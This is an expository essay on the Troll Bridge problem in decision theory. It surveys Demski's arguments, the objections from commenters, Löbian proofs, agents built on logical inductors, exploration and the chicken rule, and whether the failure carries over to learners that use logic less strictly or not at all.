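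The agent can be defended on the grounds that its belief is true. A sound agent with this code doesn't cross, and a bystander who knew the code and saw the agent cross should expect an explosion. One commenter under *Troll Bridge* argues that the agent is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is. The commenter admits that the outcome looks bad, but compares the agent to one that refuses to act until it can be sure its logic is consistent. That agent never acts, which also looks bad, but its reasoning contains no error either.

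Demski objects that the belief supports itself. Setting PA aside, either of two beliefs would hold up if the agent had it. An agent that expected 10 from crossing would cross, the troll would leave it alone, and it would get 10. An agent that expected −10 would stay and never find out what would have happened. Similarly, two programs that cooperate when they expect cooperation can be right to expect cooperation or right to expect defection. Löb's theorem leads to the worse belief, and an agent whose beliefs respect logic has to accept it.

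### The chess exchange

Demski first illustrated the objection with chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She concludes that she would bungle them, and doesn't make the move. Demski thought she should work out what the move would lead to before treating it as evidence about her own ability.

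The opposing commenter replied that this kind of inference can be sensible. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were bad, shouldn't count on playing well for the rest of the game. There seems to be no reason not to work this out in advance and be careful with moves that look especially good to a bad player but are especially bad.

Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one, and that if the reasoning on the bridge is like this, it makes sense too. But Demski still rejected a purely circular judgement, where the player thinks the move is bad because she would follow it with mistakes, and thinks she would follow it with mistakes because only someone playing badly would make such a bad move.

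The concession matters more for the proof-based agent than for the probabilistic one. A proof-based agent never takes risks and can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it has a reason to distrust crossing that doesn't depend on the Löbian argument. Demski could imagine deciding that its reasoning was more like the sensible kind. But the probabilistic agent can cross as a calculated risk, so it has no reason to think crossing is dumb before it finds the proof. Even if it had some reason for suspicion, that wouldn't justify being certain of an explosion. Demski therefore thought the debate should focus on the probabilistic agent, whose reasoning "seems completely wrong".

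Troll Bridge seems a better test case than the chess example. A chess player who has found the checkmate knows she isn't moving her queen by oversight, so the statistics about poor players no longer apply to her. Demski says the usual defences of EDT work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge.

### Does the agent think it controls arithmetic?

Several commenters thought Demski was wrong to say the agent reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent. One compared the agent to a man who jumps off a roof only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses to be insane by choosing to jump. Another pointed out that the consistency of the agent's logic controls what the agent does, rather than the reverse.

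Demski agreed with this and said it was the point of the criticism. The agent checks what its action implies and chooses accordingly, even when the implication runs from the action back to its cause. By CDT's standards, it behaves as if it controlled the cause. An EDT agent wouldn't accept that description, just as it wouldn't agree that it abstains from smoking to prevent a lesion.

Another commenter defended the agent by accepting the charge and arguing that anything can control PA's consistency in this sense. PA would be inconsistent if a ball stopped and also kept rolling. It would also be inconsistent if an agent did something that its source code implies it won't do. We think this is impossible only because we trust PA, and an agent that uses PA can't prove that PA is trustworthy.

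Demski replied that this mixes up two claims. PA proves that the ball can't both stop and not stop, so an agent that respects logic gives that event probability zero. But PA can't prove the coded statement that no PA-proof ends in a contradiction, and the agent can doubt that statement while being certain about the ball. Demski had no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA says it won't do. Demski objected instead to the results, because the agent is certain of an explosion only because it is certain of it, and it ends up worse off.

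### Is the problem unfair, or too hard?

Some defenders of proof-based decision theory have told Demski that it is perfectly reasonable for the agent to think that it controls PA's consistency here. They consider the problem unfair because the troll punishes sensible reasoning. Demski thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether the agent's belief is reasonable.

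Some versions of the troll are unfair. One commenter proposed a definition of a bad reason that, as Demski restated it, covers any crossing that PA proves to be bad. If PA proves that crossing yields −10 and an agent of any design crosses anyway, the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that crossing yields −10 for every agent, and nobody can cross safely. Demski objected that this definition assumes agents should judge actions by such proofs, which is the point in dispute. A fair troll should punish only what supporters of the decision theory would themselves recognise as a bad reason.

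The troll punishes much less in the probabilistic version. PA proves that a program written to always cross does cross, so if PA is consistent, P(cross) is 1 and the troll lets the program pass. The program gets 10, while the EDT agent gets 0. Always crossing is not good judgement in general, but the program's success makes it hard to argue that the problem gives the agent no chance. The EDT agent misses the reward because of how it uses its beliefs, even though it has no false beliefs about what it will do.

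One could also conclude that Troll Bridge is too hard and that we have to accept agents that fail it. In the discussion under the 2019 post, Demski found this more plausible than calling the agent's reasoning perfectly sound or hoping that reasonable uncertainty would make the problem go away. Demski didn't claim that such cases are common, but outlandish examples are useful because they are simple enough to show what a theory of "what would happen if" implies.

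The agent's failure to cross is harder to accept than PA's inability to prove its own consistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to every consistent system of that strength, whereas some very simple programs can cross this bridge. By the time of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski was calling the EDT agent's behaviour silly and looking for an agent that could cross while still giving probability one to whatever it had proved.

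## What happens when the agent is also uncertain about mathematics?

The agent in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge took every proof into account, however long. No real reasoner can do that, and this limitation might help, because an agent that has proved nothing about the bridge could take the gamble. Demski's reply to Sauer, that a proof removes the doubt, does not rule this out, since it applies only if a proof exists and the agent finds it.

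### Limited proof searches

According to *Troll Bridge*, a limited agent only has to respect the proofs it can see, and eventually see the Löbian one. Sauer later asked whether that proof exists for such an agent. If B is the statement that crossing yields −10, the derivation has to show that B is true if it is provable. Sauer pointed out that "provable" could mean two things here.

If "B is provable" means that PA proves B, a limited agent might still not have found the proof. The agent could then cross because it expected to gain, and the troll would have no reason to stop it. So PA can't prove that B follows from "B is provable".

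It could also mean that the agent's own search finds a proof of B. The agent would then expect −10 from crossing, and the derivation works. But a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, so it can't find all of PA. Sauer concluded from this that Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and found it strange that an omniscient agent would fall for the argument while a more limited one escaped.

Demski agreed that "provable" has to mean "found by the agent's search", but did not agree that this rules out Löb's theorem, and pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for limited searches.

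Let B(k) be the sentence "if the agent with a search limit of k characters crosses, it gets −10". The limit applies to the agent's search, while the argument about B(k) takes place in PA, which has no limit on proof length. If the derivation works for every k, Critch's theorem gives one general proof of B(k) for all k above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down.

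Suppose the general proof is a million characters long and the threshold is lower than that. An agent that checks every proof of up to two million characters will find the proof and stay off the bridge. An agent that stops at ten thousand characters might never find a proof of B(k), and might cross. Demski warned that the details are more complicated and need further assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof. Sauer's intuition therefore seems right about weak reasoners, but not about an agent that keeps thinking for longer and longer.

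### Prices for mathematical sentences

A limited agent also needs probabilities for sentences that it has neither proved nor refuted. It could start with some probabilities and update on each new proof as it would on an observation, but Demski considers this a poor way to handle logical uncertainty. *Troll Bridge* instead uses the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues.

A logical inductor sets its probabilities by running an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 75 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 75%. A theorem prover produces a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain everything that PA can prove in at most *n* characters.

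Each trader is a program that reads the prices so far and computes its orders in time polynomial in *n*. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. If the prover published the theorem on day 100, the trader would have spent $50 on shares now worth $100, and would gain another 50 cents every day after that.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. The value of a trader's holdings on any day depends on which unsettled sentences turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how low this value could ever be, but no limit to how high. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

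To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and look for prices at which the supertrader buys and sells almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. The algorithm also gives the traders budgets. It scales down any trade that could push a trader further into debt than its budget allows, in any outcome that the published theorems leave open. A trader that keeps losing money therefore loses its influence on prices.

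The price of a theorem has to approach $1. If it stayed at 98 cents after the prover had published the theorem, a trader could make 2 cents on every share without any risk. Prices can also become accurate before the prover gets to a result. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the claim that a later run will do the same gets a high price long before anyone has carried out that run. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

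If PA is sound, its consistency is a sentence of this kind. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* therefore raised again the hope that an agent would risk crossing if it wanted to cross enough. Demski answered that uncertainty doesn't really save the agent.

### Crossing for years, then stopping

An agent based on a logical inductor faces the same kind of problem every day. It calculates the conditional expectation of each action from the inductor's market prices, then takes the action with the higher expectation. For example, it calculates the probability of success given that it crosses by dividing the price of "the agent crosses and succeeds" by the price of "the agent crosses".

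The agent also explores on a small fraction of days, picking its action at random or by a rule that the market can't predict. Otherwise it might never learn that an action it had rejected was better. But when it crosses because it is exploring, it hasn't judged that crossing is a good idea, so the troll counts this as a dumb reason and blows up the bridge.

Suppose the agent explores on 1% of days and then flips a coin to decide whether to cross. If it crosses on all other days, about 0.5% of its crossings end in an explosion. With a payoff of 10 for success, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying, the average payoff from crossing is about 9.9. Logical inductors are good at learning frequencies like the explosion rate, so the agent would seem to have good reason to keep crossing.

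*Troll Bridge* claims that an agent that is also uncertain about mathematics may cross for a long time, reliably collecting its payoff of 10, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Experience won't correct it, because from then on it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time it does. If so, this is the most frustrating version of the problem, as Demski says, but the post omits the derivation, which it describes as a little more complicated than the others.

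An earlier post, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), sketches such an argument. It describes an agent that decides in two stages. On day *n*, the agent uses the prices from a much earlier day, *f*(*n*), to choose a policy, where *f*(*n*) might be the logarithm of *n*. The policy is a program that then reads the prices of day *n* and picks an action. Demski designed this agent for other problems, in which knowing too much leads an agent to choose badly. In the bridge problem, the agent gets 10 for crossing, 0 for an explosion and 5 for staying.

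Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day *n*, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the prover has published B by day *f*(*n*).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on day *n*. Either it is exploring, or it chose a policy that crosses.
3. If *n* is large enough, the prices on day *f*(*n*) reflect the proof of B. Crossing then looks worth 0 and staying looks worth 5, so the agent didn't choose a policy that crosses.
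4. So the agent is exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.

B is therefore true if the prover publishes it early enough, and Löb's theorem is supposed to give B for every sufficiently large *n*. The agent's initial beliefs make no difference. Basing the choice on an earlier market doesn't either, as long as *f*(*n*) keeps growing, but it could cause an enormous delay. If the prover published a general proof on day 1,000, and *f*(*n*) was log₂ *n*, the agent wouldn't read it until day 2^1000.

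Demski was fairly sure of the conclusion but hadn't checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, didn't believe the conclusion. He warned that both "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care. As a test case, he asked what would happen if a trader that started with 90% of the market's wealth bet heavily on crossing.

Step 3 seems to be the weak point. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a theorem approaches $1, but their bounds on how long this takes are poor. Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* that the price has moved far enough by day *f*(*n*), and a sufficiently rich trader might be able to hold the price back.

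Demski replied that in one version of logical induction, a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as the prover publishes it. A proof that crossing is bad would then eliminate the rich trader immediately, as step 3 requires. In other versions, the price rises quickly but not immediately. Demski would have been surprised if the delay changed the result, but could see how it might block the proof.

### How a proof moves the price

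*Passing Troll Bridge*, a forum post from February 2018, takes up this disagreement. It shrinks the payoffs to 1 for crossing, 0 for crossing while exploring, and 0.5 for staying, so the agent crosses whenever it thinks crossing has more than a 50% chance of success. The answer depends on fine details of the market.

If prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof is found, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross, as Demski said, because there is no delay between the proof and the belief for a rich trader to exploit.

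Although the standard algorithm has no rule that makes prices jump, a loophole in its budgets can keep Christiano's rich trader from holding out. The budgets limit how much a trader can lose, not how much it can buy. Before a proof appears, a trader with a budget of $10 can buy at most 20 shares at 50 cents, because the shares might turn out to be worthless. After the prover has published the sentence, each share is worth at least $1 in every remaining outcome. Buying at 50 cents then can't lose money, so the budget no longer restricts the purchase.

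A trader with hardly any money can therefore wait for the proof and then order as many shares as it can name. That number can be huge, since starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits. No rich trader can match an order of that size, so the proof forces the price up after all. This restores the link from "proved" to "believed", and the standard algorithm also appears to allow an agent that ends up refusing to cross.

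The loophole may also affect problems other than Troll Bridge. *Passing Troll Bridge* describes a version of the problem of the two bills in which a rich trader bets that the agent will be mauled by wolves if it takes the 10. If a proof appeared that taking the 10 yields 10, a small trader could outweigh the rich one, and the agent would take the 10. Such a proof helps to make the agent take the bill, which is the kind of link that Löbian arguments need. The post's author strongly suspects that someone could make any logical inductor settle on either bill by presenting proofs in a sufficiently contrived order. Spurious proofs would then be a problem again for agents that learn from a market.

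### A cap on trades

The third market in *Passing Troll Bridge* closes the loophole by also limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell in one day. The limit is the trader's budget plus the worst-case value of its past trades. A trader with a budget of 10 that might already have lost 4 can buy or sell at most 6 shares, even if the prover has published the sentence.

Strictly speaking, the result is no longer a logical inductor. Suppose that on day *n* the price of some theorem is still 1/*n*² of a dollar too low. A trader that buys one share a day will gain less than $2 in total. A trader that buys *n*² shares on day *n* gains $1 every day, so it exploits the market. The cap stops the second trader from correcting the price. But the post argues that all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved still hold. Their proofs mostly use traders that never trade more than they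 can afford, and the other traders can be rewritten to trade at most one share at a time.

The designer then adds a trader, the "enforcer", with a large budget. Once the market values staying within 0.005 of 0.5, the enforcer starts buying shares in "crossing succeeds" whenever they cost less than 51 cents. These bets are refunded if the agent doesn't cross. The enforcer buys more as the price falls, and at 50.5 cents it spends everything it has. Unless the other traders can outspend it, the price stays above 50.5 cents. Crossing then always looks better than staying, so the agent crosses every day except when exploration makes it stay.

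The enforcer's bets also make money, because they lead the agent to cross for a reason the troll accepts as good. The enforcer pays 50.5 cents a share, so it gains 49.5 cents per share if the agent crosses safely and loses 50.5 cents if the bridge blows up. If 1% of crossings end in an explosion, it gains 48.5 cents per share on average. Any trader that bets against it loses the same amount.

A reply to a reader's question explained why this defeats the Löbian argument. The argument depends on showing that the agent would believe a proof of "crossing leads to an explosion" and stay off the bridge. In the standard market, such a proof would guarantee a profit to anyone betting on an explosion, so someone would place a huge bet and the price would move. With the cap, nobody can bet enough to overcome the enforcer, so the agent might see the proof, disbelieve it and cross anyway. PA then can't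 prove that such a proof would keep the agent off the bridge, so the argument can't use Löb's theorem.

Although this agent can ignore proofs, it never has to ignore one about the bridge. On an ordinary day it crosses and gets 1, so the sentence "if the agent crosses today, the bridge blows up" is false, and PA doesn't prove it if PA is sound.

### What the result depends on

*Passing Troll Bridge* makes two assumptions that could fail. One is that the prover does not report explosions sooner than safe crossings. If it did, the enforcer would take its losses promptly while its winnings stayed tied up in unsettled shares, and it could go broke even though most of its bets were good. Reporting safe crossings sooner would do no harm. The simplest way to meet this condition is to let the agent observe the result of each crossing immediately.

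The post also leaves one step unproved. By its estimate, the other traders combined start with a limit of at most 7 shares, which grows by whatever they win from the enforcer. They can force the price down only if their limit overtakes the enforcer's. Classic results on "gambler's ruin" show that a player who keeps making unfavourable bets eventually goes broke. The unproved step is a related claim, that such a player will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent. The post's author was extremely confident that this is true.

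The guess looks plausible. If the enforcer starts with a budget of 1,400, the others would need to win about 700 from it to catch up. In a game of truly random, unfavourable bets, a player who starts with 7 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 700. Delayed results make the real case harder, because unsettled bets reduce what a trader can spend. The agent's exploration is also only pseudorandom, so the post puts quotation marks around the "probability" that the agent keeps crossing.

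Even if both assumptions hold, this is a narrow success. The post's author calls it a "horribly hacky" solution and expects the right one not to use exploration at all. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that reasoning loosely about logic can block the Troll Bridge proof, but worries that the approach is unprincipled.

The agent crosses because its designer gave a fortune to a trader that bets on crossing. If the designer instead gave the fortune to a trader that bets on explosions, the agent would cross only when exploring, the bridge would blow up each time, and this trader would make money too. So with the cap, whether the agent crosses depends on which traders start out rich. In the market where prices jump to $1, the agent probably stops crossing regardless.

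## Does the failure depend on details of the agent's design?

The agents that refuse to cross are short programs, so one or two lines of their code might be causing the failure. In the discussion under *Troll Bridge*, Stuart Armstrong tried changing those lines. Some changes get an agent across the bridge, but a small adjustment to the troll usually makes the agent fail again.

### The default action

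Demski's proof-based agent stays off the bridge if its search finds nothing. Armstrong pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses instead:

```
A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10": return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0": return cross
    return cross
```

In the original proof, the agent can cross only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, which contradicts the assumed proof that crossing yields −10. This agent can also cross because it found no proof, which doesn't imply that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, all three searches fail, so the agent crosses and gets 10.

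However, the same agent would also cross a bridge that the troll always blew up. PA would prove that crossing yields −10, but the agent never looks for that proof. It doesn't look for a proof that staying yields 0 either, although it is supposed to take the action with the best utility it can prove. The original code could leave out that check only because its default was to stay. A reader's transcription of Demski's agent, in the same discussion, includes it:

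```
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0": return stay
```

PA proves this from the text of U(), so an agent with this line never reaches its default. Changing the default therefore doesn't invalidate the original proof.

Armstrong also suggested keeping the default of staying but adding a line just before it that makes the agent cross if PA proves that crossing yields −10. A matching line does the same for staying. Without the check that staying yields 0, this change also blocks the proof, because crossing after a proof of −10 no longer implies a contradiction. The agent still doesn't cross, but only because its proof searches fail. It has no proof that the bridge would explode, which is the uncertainty Demski thought a proof-based agent ought to have. If the check is present, the agent never reaches the new lines.

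Demski replied, without mentioning the missing check, that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, the designer needs a way to choose that default in advance for every problem, which seems impossible. Demski also proposed changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent *or* if the agent crosses by default. The agent would no longer reason as if it controlled PA's consistency, but it would still conclude, by a circular argument, that crossing leads to an explosion.

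Demski warned that this variant was unchecked. The conclusion follows, because an agent that has proved that crossing yields −10 can now cross only by default or through an inconsistency, and the troll punishes both. But Armstrong's agent doesn't act on it. The agent proves that the bridge will blow up, finds none of the proofs on its list, and so crosses by default and gets −10. To stay, it needs the check that staying yields 0.

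### Searching over expected utilities

Armstrong's next agent searches over expected utilities. If all probabilities and utilities are multiples of 1/*n*, every expected utility is a multiple of 1/*n*². With utilities between −10 and 10 in steps of a tenth, for example, the agent has 2,001 values to try. It starts with the highest value and looks for a proof that either action yields it, then moves to the next value down. Armstrong thought the Löbian argument would fail for this agent, but Demski saw no reason why it should:

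1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the search stops at 0 if it gets that far. The agent must therefore have found a proof that crossing yields 0 or more.
3. PA has now proved two different values for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. A false premise implies anything, so PA proves that crossing yields the highest value on the list. If the agent checks crossing before staying, it crosses immediately, and PA can prove that it does.
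5. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. So PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

Armstrong conceded that Demski was "entirely correct", but step 4 depends on the order in which the agent checks the two actions. For an agent that checks staying first, Demski argued that PA would have to prove that the agent doesn't stay either. The argument shows only that PA proves that a proof of this exists, which is weaker.

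An agent that checks staying before crossing gets across safely. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that staying yields the highest value, and the agent would find that proof first and stay. So if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the troll leaves the agent alone. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that crossing yields 10. The agent finds this proof, crosses and gets 10.

The sceptic is therefore right about the original troll, since swapping two checks is enough to beat it. But the probabilistic troll instead punishes an agent that crosses because it was certain it wouldn't. The equivalent troll for proofs blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that it won't. With that troll, the argument is complete after step 3, and the order of the checks no longer matters. If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't cross when it will, so this troll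 would never blow up the bridge, whichever agent crosses. The agent still proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross.

The agent that maximises expected utility also has a default, which is to stay if both actions look equally good. *Troll Bridge* considers an agent that crosses in a tie, and has the troll punish crossing in a tie as well. With these payoffs the troll doesn't need the extra rule, because once PA has proved that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, the actions aren't tied. The tie-breaking rule matters only if an explosion is exactly as good as staying, and then the agent loses nothing by crossing.

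### From the chicken rule to exploration

Demski connects the chicken rule to ordinary exploration through a chain of four rules:

- Take an action if PA proves that you won't take it.
- Take an action if you give it a probability of zero.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small threshold.
- Take an action at random with some small probability.

The first two rules are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the sentences that PA refutes. The threshold extends the second rule to actions that the agent thinks are very unlikely, since its beliefs about their results are probably poor. *Musings on Exploration*, a forum post, explains why using conditional probability, which is calculated by dividing by the probability of the action. If the numerator is wrong by 0.001, the conditional probability is wrong by 0.002 for an action with probability 0.5, but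 by 0.1 for an action with probability 0.01.

The last two rules get their randomness from different sources. Under the threshold rule, an agent takes a different action if it becomes too confident about what it will do, so it can't fully predict itself. The last rule uses randomness from outside the agent. All four rules keep every action possible. The chicken rule lets the agent reason about each action without contradiction, and exploration gives it experience of each action.

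An agent with a sound logic never uses the first rule in the chain, and it never uses the second if it gives some probability to everything PA doesn't refute. Agents with the last two rules do take actions because of them, so a troll that punishes exploration does blow up some bridges.

### An agent that explores

Suppose an agent faces the bridge in many rounds and explores in 1% of them, like the logical-inductor agent in the previous section. Otherwise it follows the chicken rule for actions of probability zero, and then takes the action with the higher expected utility, breaking ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. The agent's beliefs respect logic, as before. For any particular round, PA can reason as follows:

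1. Suppose PA proves that crossing in this round yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses in this round. It was exploring, or it gave crossing a probability of zero, or crossing looked at least as good as staying.
3. PA also proves that staying yields 0. If the agent compared the two actions, it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it didn't cross for that reason.
4. If the agent was exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. If it gave crossing a probability of zero, its logic must be inconsistent, because a consistent logic can't rule out an action that the agent might take by exploring. The troll blows up the bridge in that case too.
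5. So if the agent crosses in this round, it gets −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing in this round yields −10. The agent therefore crosses only when it explores, in 0.5% of rounds, and the bridge blows up every time. Its average payoff is −0.05 per round. If it crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would average 9.85.

This agent takes every proof into account from the start, so it has no early run of successful crossings, unlike an agent that learns from a logical inductor's prices.

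### Is it fair to tailor the troll to the agent?

Each time someone changes the agent, Demski changes the troll, which can look like cheating. *Musings on Exploration* argues that punishing exploration is unfair because a similar troll could defeat nearly any method of learning by trial and error. For example, some methods give a bonus to options that would provide useful information, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing was large. A troll could even target people who cross because they want to try something unusual.

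The post initially makes an exception for Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step for a troll to detect. This method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. A commenter replied that the method is still random and so still vulnerable. The author then described a troll that would exploit this randomness by blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses when crossing isn't its highest-ranked action.

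The post compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial. We learn what causes what by trying things at random, so we shouldn't expect good results in a world that punishes random trials. This seems right about an agent that learns only from experience. The troll shows it a biased sample of crossings, and the agent draws a reasonable conclusion from that sample.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* offers two tests that separate such cases from the real Troll Bridge. First, the agent should fail regardless of its initial beliefs. The case of a troll that punishes only exploration doesn't pass this test for a simple learner, because a learner that starts optimistic about crossing can keep crossing safely. Second, it should seem that the agent could cross safely if it tried. If a troll blew up the bridge under everyone, staying would be the right answer.

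The exploring agent that reasons logically meets both tests. It refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are, even though it could cross safely in 99% of rounds. The troll that punishes crossing against a proof is even harder to call unfair, because it never harms anyone if PA is sound. In that case, the agent loses 10 by avoiding a punishment it would never have received.

Tailoring the troll to the agent also has a purpose. Demski is criticising one decision theory at a time and wants the troll to punish crossing for a reason that the theory's supporters would call bad. A search finding nothing seems to be such a reason. Crossing because both options looked equally good is less obviously a mistake, so a troll that punishes ties is harder to defend, but the argument doesn't need that troll.

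### An attempt to catch every agent

If the troll can adapt to each agent, perhaps one argument could defeat them all. The commenter who proposed punishing any crossing that PA proves to be bad later tried a different definition, aimed at Demski's own view of counterfactuals. On that view, an agent may keep its counterfactual expectations separate from what it has proved, but they should match what happens when it acts. The commenter therefore let the troll punish an agent whose expectation about crossing was wrong. Assuming that the agent expects more than −10 from staying, the argument ran:

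1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it expected more than −10 from crossing, and that expectation was wrong.
3. Both are bad reasons, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

Demski objected to step 2. The expectation is wrong only if crossing actually yields −10. Step 1 supposes only that PA *proves* that it does, and the argument is supposed to justify going from "PA proves X" to X. The commenter agreed that this step was a mistake.

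Another problem with the troll's rule is that it doesn't determine what the troll does. Suppose an agent crosses expecting 10. The troll can follow the rule by leaving the bridge alone, since the expectation is then right and there is nothing to punish, or by blowing up the bridge, since the expectation is then wrong and the agent should be punished.

The commenter then suggested that an agent's expectation should count as a bad reason if it conflicts with something the agent has proved. That would repair the argument, but Demski replied that such a troll punishes anyone who doesn't evaluate actions by logical implication. The right answer would then be not to cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* makes the same point about a troll that punishes any departure from EDT. We already know that an EDT agent doesn't cross, so nobody should, and there is no dilemma.

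### What the surviving arguments share

The arguments that survive these changes all rely on the same three conditions:

- If PA proves that an action yields some utility, the agent values the action at that utility.
- The agent could take the action for some reason other than a sound judgement that it is worthwhile, and the troll punishes it for doing so.
- PA can prove both of these facts about the agent and the troll.

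The default action, the search order and the tie-breaking rule matter only when they affect one of these conditions. Armstrong's agent with the new default gets past the original troll because it has a way of crossing that the troll doesn't punish.

The universal argument failed because it required the first condition but covered agents that don't meet it. The agent with capped trades in *Passing Troll Bridge* doesn't meet it either. Christiano's rich trader could make the third condition fail, because PA might be unable to prove that prices follow proofs in time.

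The second condition is the hardest to remove by changing the agent's design. Even the agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which has no explicit chicken rule, would take the risky action if PA were inconsistent. An agent that relies on the chicken rule can't drop it without becoming vulnerable to spurious proofs again.

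## Do all agents that use logic face the same problem?

The agents that Armstrong tried to repair all had logic built into them. Most reasoners use logic less strictly. They learn rules of inference over time, hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent, and don't search for a proof before acting. For this reason, a commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* thought that Troll Bridge concerned only a very specific kind of agent. Demski replied that it concerns "basically agents who use logic at all", including agents with probabilities if their expectations respect logic.

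### From built-in logic to learned logic

The commenter still found the class too narrow. An agent that uses its beliefs as axioms needs them to be consistent, because it can prove anything from a single contradiction, and no human has perfectly consistent beliefs.

Demski replied that only the axioms have to be consistent, and that they can state what probabilities the agent has. Suppose an algorithm gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These probabilities add up to more than 1, but PA can prove without contradiction that the algorithm outputs both. In the same way, a proof-based agent could look for proofs about the expectations of a logical inductor's market and act on those expectations.

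Demski added that proof-based agents are only a model, but a good one, because results about them often carry over to more complex decision theories. The commenter doubted this and drew a comparison with rocketry. Someone might prove that a manoeuvre is impossible for perfectly elliptical orbits, using an argument that fails if the orbit is even slightly off. No real orbit is a perfect ellipse, so the theorem would have little bearing on real rockets. Logic seems even more brittle, since a few small errors invalidate a proof but leave an orbit nearly right.

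In a reply on Open Philanthropy's website, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be logic-based. The researcher defended logic as a tool for studying how to manage uncertainty when a reasoner can't deduce everything that follows from what it knows, which any general reasoner has to do. This is a good reason to study logic-based agents, but it doesn't establish that any particular failure of theirs carries over to other agents.

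Another commenter on the same post made a stronger case for the broad claim, one that doesn't require building PA into the agent. Let S be whatever system the agent uses to work out what would happen if it acted. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and S is inconsistent. S then proves that crossing yields −10, by the original argument with S in place of PA.

The commenter admitted that S needs many of PA's properties. For example, S must be able to describe its own proofs, which a system with addition but no multiplication can't do. But S doesn't have to look like a theorem prover. The commenter worried that a system that doesn't run on proofs might still implement something a lot like logic. It would then have a property a lot like inconsistency, which a troll could use as its trigger.

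Demski called this a "serious concern" and gave the example of a version of logical induction that keeps the market but has no logic in it. An agent based on this market doesn't seem to have a Troll Bridge problem. But if the market comes to believe strongly in something like PA, Demski expects the agent to become vulnerable. This could happen if traders who bet according to PA kept winning and came to dominate the prices.

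The commenter also argued that better learning wouldn't help. A good learner should learn to make the inferences we consider good. Nobody can point to a bad inference in the Troll Bridge argument, and more data wouldn't reveal one. So a good learner should accept the argument and refuse to cross.

Demski disagreed that nobody can point to the mistake, and argued that it is inferring a low expected value for crossing from the proved statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If Demski is right, a learner could accept every line of the proof and still cross.

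The argument about learned logic also has a gap, because it relies on code that ties crossing to what S proves. An agent that has merely learned to trust S has no such code. Someone would have to show that, by the day in question, the agent trusts S enough for a proof to decide what it does. Christiano raised a similar doubt about whether a logical inductor's prices follow proofs quickly enough.

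### Learners without logic

A typical reinforcement learner uses rewards to learn which actions to take. It doesn't reason about proofs, but a troll can still punish it for exploring.

Suppose a learner values each action at the average payoff it has received from that action, counting its initial guess as one payoff. It takes the action with the higher value, except in 1% of rounds, when it flips a coin to choose. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses because of the coin flip.

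If the learner starts by valuing crossing at 2 and staying at 0, it will most likely cross in the first round and get 10. This raises the value of crossing to 6, and explosions are then usually too rare to make it stop crossing. If it instead starts by valuing crossing at −1, it stays unless the coin flip forces it to cross, so its first crossing yields −10 and lowers the value to −5.5. Every later crossing lowers the value further.

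The second learner loses the same 10 as the agents that reason logically in nearly every round. Demski considers this unfortunate but not a real case of Troll Bridge. Demski's first test for a real case is that the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and this learner avoids the problem if it starts with a more favourable guess.

A harsher troll can make every learner fail. Suppose it blows up the bridge unless the agent has a record of successful crossings to learn from. A pessimistic learner crosses only to explore and an optimistic one crosses at once, but neither has a record on its first crossing, so the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. No learner can ever cross successfully and start building a record.

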